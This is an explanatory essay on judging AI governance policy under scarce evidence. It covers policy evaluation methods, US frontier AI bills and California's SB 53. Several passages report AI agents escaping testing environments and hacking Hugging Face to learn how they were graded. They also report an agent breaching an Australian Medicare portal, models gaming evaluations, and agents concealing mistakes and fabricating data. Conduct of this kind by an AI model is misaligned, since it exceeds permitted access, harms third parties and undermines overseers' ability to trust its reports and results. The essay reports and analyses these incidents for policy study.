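# How to evaluate AI governance policy when experiments are scarce, causal chains are long and worldviews conflict

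## What policy evaluation needs and why advanced AI makes it hard

Policy evaluation is the study of whether a public policy achieves its aims, at what cost and for whom. AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. In 2026, the two came together as legislators considered which rules, if any, to place on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, so a rule on that model affects many parts of the economy at once.

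Governments have good methods for evaluating policies on wages, medicine and schooling. Those methods need data and comparisons that are seldom available for advanced AI, and people who work on AI governance disagree about which methods to use instead.

### Outcome, counterfactual, comparison

An evaluator starts with an outcome, something that the policy should change and that someone can measure: employment, deaths, test scores. Next comes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to that outcome without the policy. The effect is the difference between them:

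effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without the policy

Nobody observes the same people both with and without a policy at the same time. Someone who finds a job after a training course might have found one anyway. Evaluators therefore use a comparison to estimate the outcome they can't observe, and methods differ mainly in how good that estimate is.

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of what would have happened without a policy. In 2008 the US state of Oregon had money to extend Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to about 10,000 more adults. About 90,000 signed up, and the state drew names by lottery. Because chance alone decided who won, the economists Amy Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and their colleagues could treat later differences between winners and losers as effects of insurance. After about two years, insurance had increased the use of health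 care and reduced depression and financial strain, but it had not clearly improved blood pressure or cholesterol.

Legislatures rarely assign policies at random, so researchers often use quasi-experiments, which compare groups that a policy happened to affect with groups it did not. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. Average employment rose by about 0.6 full-time jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, which gives an estimated effect of roughly 2.8 extra jobs per restaurant, whereas the textbook prediction was a loss. The estimate holds only if New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania's. It also depends on how employment is measured. David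 Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records instead of the telephone survey and found that employment had fallen.

Legislators often need an estimate of a policy's effects before they vote on it, and that estimate can only be as good as the measurements it draws on. In 2014 the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's forecasting agency, estimated that a federal minimum wage of $10.10 would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to a million, and would lift about 900,000 people out of poverty. No one had tried that wage nationwide, but the agency could still produce a range because economists had spent decades measuring the effects of smaller increases.

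### One world and rare events

Little such evidence exists for frontier AI. Researchers have begun to study AI rules already in force, but the demand for frontier rules comes from concern about different outcomes: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. No one may cause a catastrophe to test whether a law prevents it. A comparison group is also hard to find because a handful of companies build frontier models and sell them around the world, and a national rule on those companies covers all of them on the same day.

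Trials are also slow compared with AI progress. Oregon's researchers waited two years for their main health results, and a two-year trial of a rule for frontier models would produce results about systems no longer at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks about half an hour long, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the strongest models had gone well past that.

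The rarity of catastrophes adds a difficulty of its own, and a small calculation gives its size. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, independently from year to year, and that a policy cuts it to 0.5%. The probability of ten quiet years is then:

- without the policy: 0.99^10 = 90.4%
- with the policy: 0.995^10 = 95.1%

A quiet decade is likely whether the policy works as described or does nothing. An observer who starts at even odds between the two should, after ten quiet years, put the probability that the policy works at 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.904), or 51.3%. Without other evidence, it would take about 585 quiet years in total to reach 95%.

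A catastrophe would be better evidence, though still not good, and it would come only after the harm had happened. The chance of at least one in ten years is 9.6% without the policy and 4.9% with it, so after seeing one, the same observer's confidence that the policy works should fall from 50% to about 34%.

Yet the policy in this example lowers the chance of a catastrophe within the decade by 4.7 percentage points, which most people would count as a large achievement for any law. A policy can matter this much and still have an effect that is very hard to measure. Ten years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence that the law works.

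The usual workaround is to count something more frequent, as aviation regulators do when they study near misses as well as crashes. AI also has incidents to count. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) starts from recent cases in which autonomous agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. A regulator could track whether such escapes become rarer after a new rule. But fewer escapes mean a lower risk of catastrophe only if escapes tend to lead to catastrophes, and counting escapes can't show whether they do.

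### Long causal chains

A causal chain is the sequence of steps by which a policy is supposed to change an outcome. Suppose a law requires companies to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, and one aim is to prevent an attack with a pathogen that a model helped to design. The agency in charge has to hire people who can test such models, and their tests have to reveal the dangerous capability. Officials have to act on the result, possibly against a company with a lot of money at stake. The company has to fix the model or withhold it. Finally, the would-be attacker must not find the same help elsewhere, such as in a foreign model or a stolen copy. A minimum wage affects employment in one or two steps, but this law needs all five to hold, so modest doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about whether the law would prevent the attack.

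There is evidence for some of these doubts. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. They also report that in 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies released these models with additional safeguards. An approving agency would often face similarly inconclusive results, and the law's effect would depend on how officials responded to them.

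The causal chain can also change once the law is in place. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a regulation becomes part of the system it regulates. Firms learn which features trigger an obligation and design around them. They move activities across organisational or national borders, or pass risk on to the customers who build on their models. Compliance can then rise while harm moves somewhere with less monitoring, and the main effects may appear only years later, when nobody can undo them. Under an approval requirement, for example, a developer could keep its strongest model for internal use and release a weaker one, or launch first in a country without the rule.

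Paz then goes too far in claiming that better risk assessment cannot fix the problem because the error lies in treating risk as a fixed attribute of an AI system. Banks also adapt to their regulators, yet economists have measured how much lending moves to firms outside capital rules when those rules tighten. Adaptation means an evaluation has to cover more and takes longer, but it is still possible. Paz's practical lesson is that an evaluator who looks only at the regulated companies will tend to overstate what the rule achieved.

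### Different worldviews

In AI governance, unlike in most policy disputes, the two sides may not be worried about even roughly the same world. A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs and values about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it is and what matters most.

Even when people share the same values, disagreement about facts can affect their judgment of a policy more than anything an evaluation finds. Two officials might read the same excellent study and agree that an approval requirement halves the yearly risk of catastrophe, but one believes that risk is 1% a year and the other 0.01%. Over ten years, the law removes 4.7 percentage points of risk by the first official's estimate and 0.05 of a point by the second's. That is nearly a hundred times less, so to the second official the same paperwork and delay no longer seem justified.

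Waiting will not quickly bring the two officials into agreement. Without the law, the probability of ten quiet years is 90.4% if the worried official is right and 99.9% if the relaxed one is. Someone who initially gave each view a 50% chance should, after ten quiet years, give the relaxed view about 52.5%. Other kinds of evidence may resolve the disagreement faster, and researchers have studied disagreement among experts to find out.

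Even if both officials settle on 1%, they can still disagree about values. General-purpose AI is already useful in health care and scientific research, so an approval process that delays a model by some months also delays whatever good it would do. The process also gives officials power over who may publish a powerful technology, which some people regard as a danger in itself. Measurement can't settle how many months of delay a cut of 4.7 points is worth, or whether the generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing count for as much as people now alive.

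A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a policy. The yearly risk is a crux for the two officials, but the effect of the law is not, so funding a better study of the law for them would be a poor use of money.

### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

Standard risk assessment estimates how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. Régis and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for cases where nobody can reliably estimate likelihood, severity or both. In cybersecurity, their example, analysts may know that advanced AI can help with certain hacking tasks but have no sound way to estimate how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy. Past data are thin, models change quickly, and a model's behaviour in a controlled test does not always predict its behaviour in use.

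Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. An approval requirement for frontier models involves all three problems: the five-step causal chain is uncertain, the two officials' probabilities differ a hundredfold, and the harm from delay is hard to value. The usual way to choose a policy is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and pick the highest total. This can still be done under deep uncertainty, but the totals depend mostly on who chose the numbers.

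Governments have to decide anyway, since leaving things as they are is also a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments that act too early may entrench interventions that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

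Waiting too long and entrenching an ineffective rule are both serious risks. Waiting gets more attention because the disasters it might allow are easy to picture, but entrenchment is a familiar problem in regulation. Once companies have built compliance departments around a rule and an agency has built its staff around it, a finding that the rule does nothing may not be enough to remove it. Régis and colleagues add that this dilemma arises partly because developers know far more about their systems than governments do. Some of the missing evidence therefore already exists inside companies, and a law could require them to disclose it. The rest, such as data on how often a capability leads to an actual attack, does not exist yet.

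### Approval before release in the US Congress

By early December 2026, three serious proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what must happen before a release.

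| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
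| What governs release | No binding federal safety standards; government can block dangerous models | Government approval for each advanced model | Government-set safety standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |

The MONITOR Act is a clear example of an approval requirement because it bars release without approval. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff presented it as oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development.

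The FRONTIER Act leans towards process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as documentation and reporting. According to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), the original July text required developers to publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the regulator, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under such a rule, a company must disclose its risk assessment but does not need anyone to agree with it before releasing the model.

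The SAFE AI Act goes furthest into substantive regulation, meaning rules on what developers may build or release. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping its strongest model in-house. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and says it would adapt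 as the technology changes.

The SAFE draft's emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, evaluators could not start measuring the effects of its main provisions until mid-2028.

The right counterfactual for these bills is existing federal policy, not a world in which companies release whatever they like. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary framework for testing models before deployment. As Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the testing window was 30 days, and the order could not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The same month the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable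 and Mythos, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that this turned the voluntary framework into de facto licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

If that account is right, the effect of the MONITOR Act is the difference between a statutory licence and an informal one whose terms are secret. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the bill as formalising the administration's current approach. A before-and-after study might then find little change in what companies release, and a careless reader would conclude that approval requirements have no effect, even though informal approval was already in place when the study began. An evaluator would first have to reconstruct the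 informal system, probably from interviews and leaks.

### Six views on how to judge such a policy

People who accept everything above still draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that a government should have strong evidence of both the danger and the remedy before it imposes a burdensome rule like pre-release approval, because mistaken rules tend to stay in place. Others would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as mandatory incident reports and published test results, and decide on approval once they have that evidence. Advocates of precaution answer that lack of proof should not delay protection against grave harm, so a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Supporters of resilience would strengthen society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm from any source, since that capacity is useful even if every forecast about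 AI turns out wrong. Forecasters would estimate the probability of important outcomes if a bill passes and if it fails, and would choose between policies by comparing those estimates. Analysts who start from deep uncertainty would look for a policy that does acceptably across many plausible futures rather than the best policy under a single forecast.

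## The case for waiting for strong evidence

Courts require more proof to send someone to prison than to order them to pay a debt, because a wrongful prison term does more damage and can't be undone. Many people who work on AI policy apply the same principle to laws. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), written by seventeen academics, is the best-known statement of this view. It says that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It was published in September 2024, five days before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models.

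### Why a rule that lasts needs more proof

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much permanence matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some AI danger is real. A rule against it costs C a year whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm worth B a year if it is. Once passed, the rule stays for ten years. Suppose also that one more year of research would settle whether the danger exists. The expected results are:

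- pass the rule now: 10 × (0.2B − C) = 2B − 10C
- wait a year, then pass it only if the danger is real: 9 × 0.2 × (B − C) = 1.8B − 1.8C

Passing the rule now is better only if B is more than 41 times C. If the legislature could repeal the rule after a year when it learned that the danger was imaginary, the threshold would fall to 5 times C. Most of the case for waiting therefore comes from the difficulty of repeal.

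The rest comes from the research. If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, the threshold would fall back to 5 even for a rule that could never be repealed, because the legislature would face the same choice a year later with less time left to benefit. The case for waiting therefore depends on evidence arriving soon.

### What to do while waiting

Supporters of a high standard of evidence disagree about what a government should do until that standard is met. Bommasani and colleagues want it to gather evidence, and they called for more research on AI risks, work on what developers should disclose, and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. In July 2025 the same seventeen authors and three others went further, urging governments to make large AI companies disclose their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models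 in good faith.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, mainly wants lawmakers to show restraint. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that they should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He cites the academics in support and calls for thorough research, but doesn't say who should do it or what companies should reveal to the researchers, which is a serious gap given the arithmetic above.

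Newsom only partly belongs among those who would wait for strong evidence, though critics often place him there. SB 1047, which he vetoed, would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science" but agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of their use, and that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the month before the veto, and a year later he signed SB 53, a transparency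 law for frontier developers.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. An evaluator finds it by the same subtraction used for a policy, with the AI model in the policy's place:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

A chatbot that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little if Wikipedia carries the same description. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns models that anyone can download. One of their examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

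1. Name the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws they can exploit.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, pay outsiders who report flaws and search their own code.
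4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with a downloadable model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

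The paper judged this marginal risk to be low. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce such images of specific people, victims had already suffered, and plausible defences looked weak.

Casado uses "marginal risk" more narrowly, to mean a "new class of risk" that requires a basic change in policy. Faked sexual images are an old problem that AI has made much worse, so their marginal risk is large by Kapoor's procedure but arguably zero by Casado's definition. Two people who both promise to regulate marginal risk can therefore disagree about which harms to regulate.

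The result also depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious attack was 1% with the tools of 2023, and five new models in a row each add 0.3 of a percentage point. The fifth model then brings the risk to 2.5%, a rise of 1.5 points from the 2023 baseline. A regulator that instead compares each model with the best one already on sale would see a rise of 0.3 of a point each time, and might approve all five. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, finds that some companies let themselves weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

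European transport regulators also require that a new system add no more risk than the current state of the art, a rule cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The rule is sensible for railways because existing ones are acceptably safe. Nobody has shown that recent AI models are acceptably safe, so a government that wants to use marginal risk in law should fix the baseline at a date before those models existed.

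### What a false alarm costs

Casado gives two examples of fears that did not come true on any scale. Many people thought GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, was too dangerous to release, and many expected faked videos to distort the 2024 US presidential election. The GPT-2 example is better evidence against permanent rules than against caution. OpenAI's caution did little harm, because it released the full model after about nine months. If a legislature had written the same fear into law, developers might have needed a licence for text generators of that strength for years afterwards.

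Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If getting approval for a model costs $10 million in testing and legal work, a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb it, while a start-up may give up. On a podcast from his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Casado argued that uncertainty about regulation already favours large companies, discourages developers from releasing open models and pushes researchers towards Chinese ones. The firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden, so his argument partly reflects its interests, but a fixed cost is still harder for a small company to bear than for a large one.

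A law can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 in effect did by covering only the most expensive models. But Newsom objected that small models may be dangerous too, and that the law would give the public a "false sense of security". A rule wide enough to cover every dangerous model would address that objection, but it would also burden small firms.

A report by a group that Newsom had asked for advice soon gave his point some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had shown how developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below a fixed threshold for computing power each year unless someone kept revising it.

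The benefits lost to a needless delay are harder to see. A patient who would have benefited if a drug had been discovered a year earlier never learns of the loss. Supporters of a high standard of evidence think legislators tend to ignore such losses because nobody complains about them.

### The objection that the evidence is biased

The case for waiting assumes that the evidence will be a fair sample of the facts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that it will not be, because companies control much of it. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes produced threats against them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from the incident.

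The evidence also depends on what researchers can easily measure. Developers can train a model to stop producing openly racist statements and confirm it with a simple test, but subtler prejudice persists in the words the model associates with different groups. Unprecedented harms leave no data before they happen. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings before the 1986 disaster.

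AI researchers also have financial ties to industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most computer science academics in one survey had at some point taken funding or a job from a large technology company. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 paper did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms.

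Casper and colleagues compare the debate over AI regulation with the earlier one over tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his testimony beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

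The best reply is that this testimony came in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence by then met any reasonable standard, and a Congress that honestly applied a high one would have acted. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by disputing strong evidence, which is a reason to have trustworthy people judge the evidence, not to regulate without it. Companies can also be biased in more than one direction. An AI company may hide an embarrassing failure, but it may also exaggerate the power of its products to impress investors, or welcome costly rules that keep out competitors.

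The authors' industry ties are a reason to check the argument, but it holds up, because the reasoning about hard-to-repeal rules doesn't depend on who pays the person making it. The group disclosed its affiliations in 2025, including part-time employment at Meta and a seat on the board of Inflection AI. Casado was more candid at a conference, where he admitted to a venture capitalist's bias and said that someone in that position should not drive the conversation (Fortune, 2024).

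The reply works much better for Bommasani's group than for Casado. If companies hold the evidence and have reasons not to share it, a government that waits without demanding disclosure may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules, and they mainly criticise those who would also postpone rules that produce evidence. On a costly, binding law, they are closer to the academics they criticise than the tone of the exchange suggests.

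### What would count as enough

Bommasani and colleagues did not specify how strong the evidence should be. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches conditions to responses. Casper and colleagues reply that these are too vague to use, and that existing work arguably meets some of them already. They are right, and this is a weakness because people can raise an unwritten standard whenever new evidence arrives.

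The blueprint is the most promising part. People who disagree about whether models will ever help to make weapons could still agree in advance on what to do if a particular test showed that models can. For biological weapons, researchers might give half of a group of untrained volunteers a model and the other half only a search engine, then measure how far each half gets with harmless versions of the necessary tasks. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information. By June 2025, Bommasani and Singer's group had reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that OpenAI expected its models soon to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

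That report also counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Physicists can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of the explosion. No comparable theory links an AI test score to an attack, so the analogy supports using prediction in general more than it supports any particular prediction about AI.

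The standard requires evidence both that a danger exists and that the remedy works. A government could gather some evidence about the remedy before passing a law. For instance, it could ask developers to plant known dangerous abilities in test models, then count how many its evaluators find.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began to provide a kind of evidence that had been missing. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely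 unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases of AI misbehavior under a new disclosure policy. They included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, and all arose in training or evaluation (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). A month later the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred.

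These incidents are evidence that loss of control is not purely hypothetical. An agent that breaks into a computer system without a human attacker is also a good candidate for Casado's "new class of risk". The incidents support Casper and colleagues' argument about disclosure as well, because a legislator who weighed the published evidence in July would have missed most of them. But the direct harm was small, and nineteen reports chosen by one company are not a sound basis for estimating how often such incidents happen.

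Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2024 paper, have changed their position most clearly. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, and for doubting that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on catastrophe. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast models could improve at hacking. They now think agents may soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible and that this warrants urgent action, though they are not certain. Kapoor's 2024 analysis had rated one such risk as low, on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would hold, so the procedure had at least recorded the assumption that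 might fail.

They still hold the rest of their view and want governments to deal with specific risks one at a time. They read the incidents as a sign that warnings come early, while agents are still bad at hiding what they have done. They favour making companies liable for their agents' actions and setting standards for how companies control those agents. Casado's preference for regulating the use of AI rather than its development fits the new evidence less well, since the Hugging Face attack happened before anyone outside OpenAI had used the AI involved.

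### How this view judges approval before release

By this standard, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would impose too much too soon. It would apply to every advanced model whatever its use, and Congress would find it hard to repeal. The incidents don't justify it, because most of the published detail concerns agents in training or evaluation, before a release requirement would apply. They give more support to supervision inside companies, such as the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment, but that is at least as heavy a commitment and needs its own evidence.

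Congress could reduce the evidence needed to justify a law by making the law easier to undo. An approval requirement that covered one well-tested hazard and expired after two years unless Congress renewed it would need much less proof than a permanent one, as the fall from 41 to 5 suggests. The informal federal licensing that the Center for American Progress describes is harder to justify by this standard because its terms are secret, so it has no known end date and outsiders cannot study its effects. A consistent advocate of waiting for evidence should object to it more than to a temporary statute.

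## The case for rules that produce evidence

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if evidence emerges in the meantime, and Casper and colleagues expect little to emerge unless a law requires it. They accept that ignorance about AI's risks may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think "the exact opposite applies" to process rules, such as reporting duties. A government gains more from making developers test, document and report when it knows less about the risks.

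They compare AI with food. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a government should have evidence of harm before it imposes one. A nutrition label is a process rule. A government can make manufacturers print how much sugar a cereal contains without first proving that sugar is dangerous, and the label helps researchers find out whether it is.

A process rule also doesn't need to be as precise. Casper and colleagues agree with critics of SB 1047 that a model's cost and size are poor guides to danger, and would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used them to keep a model off the market. But if developers only have to register models above the threshold, the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork for a harmless model.

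### Fifteen ways to learn more

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for rules that produce evidence, none of which depends on a view about which AI risk matters most. The objectives fall into five groups according to what a government would learn.

| What a government would learn | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Which models exist and what went into them | Registration of frontier models, released or not; basic information on each model and its intended uses; reports on computing power |
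| How dangerous they may be | Developers' own risk assessments; assessments by independent third parties |
| How well developers have prepared | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| What happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
| Whether the other evidence is reliable | Government AI institutes; access to the documents for officials and the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

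Only the fourth group yields direct evidence of harm. The second yields predictions, which are useful only if someone competent and independent makes or checks them, so the second group depends heavily on the last.

A company that looks hard for a product's dangers can end up worse off in court than one that never looked, and voluntary disclosure makes this problem worse. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down such dangers, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 ruling against Ford as a case where this happened. The proposal to let courts compare documents addresses the problem because, if every developer has to document its risks and a court can compare their documents, a developer is no longer safer if it doesn't look for dangers.

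In February 2025 the authors checked which of the 15 objectives governments had met. The European Union had fully met nine and partly met five more. The United States had met one, by having a government AI institute.

### What a test is worth

Testing and reporting cost money, so a government needs some idea of what the evidence is worth. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if the decision-maker learns more first. Suppose a strict rule costs 10 and prevents all harm from some AI risk. There is a 20% chance that the risk is high, in which case having no rule costs 100; otherwise, having no rule costs nothing.

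**With no further evidence**, the expected cost of having no rule is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The strict rule costs 10, so the government adopts it.

With perfect information, the government adopts the rule only when the risk is high. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the information is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

**With a test that detects 90% of high-risk cases and gives false alarms in 10% of the others**, the government adopts the rule only after an alarm:

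- chance of an alarm: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, so the rule costs 2.6 on average
- chance of a high risk that the test misses: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, which costs 2 on average
- total: 4.6, so the test is worth 10 − 4.6 = 5.4

**If the test detects only 60% of high risks, with the same false alarm rate**, the chance of a missed high risk is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and the chance of a low risk with no alarm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. When there is no alarm, the probability of high risk is therefore 8 / 80 = 10%. The expected cost of having no rule is then 10, the same as the cost of the rule. The test is worth nothing, because the government gains nothing by dropping the rule when there is no alarm and would keep it after an alarm anyway.

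A test that catches most of the dangerous cases can thus be worthless, while a better one provides two-thirds of the value of perfect information. Legislators who want evidence should care a great deal about its quality, since a law that merely requires "testing" may achieve very little.

The example also shows why this view appeals to people who disagree about AI. The 90% test is useful to anyone who starts with a probability of high risk between about 1.2% and 50%, so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 40 could both want it. An official below that range would do nothing even after an alarm, and one above it would impose the rule even after an all-clear.

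All of this assumes that the result comes back before the harm does, and that somebody has the power to act on it.

### What California and the EU require

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" without taking a position on any particular bill. Randomised trials can be required in medicine, they noted, but AI does not yet have even a rigorous science of evaluation. Under their motto, "trust but verify", developers would publish information about their systems and outside evaluators would check it, with legal protection for good-faith testing. Whistleblowers would also be protected. A reporting system would record harms that appeared after release, and agencies could deal with many of them under their existing powers.

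California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopts key elements of that report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties reserved for developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties:

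- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- publish a report before making a new frontier model available
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent harm, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. The state must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. By then it must also begin yearly reviews of which models the law covers, which partly addresses the worry that efficient new models will fall below a fixed threshold.

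The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would apparently meet neither condition. The agent incidents of 2026 provided some of the year's most informative evidence, but the law might not have required developers to report much of it to California.

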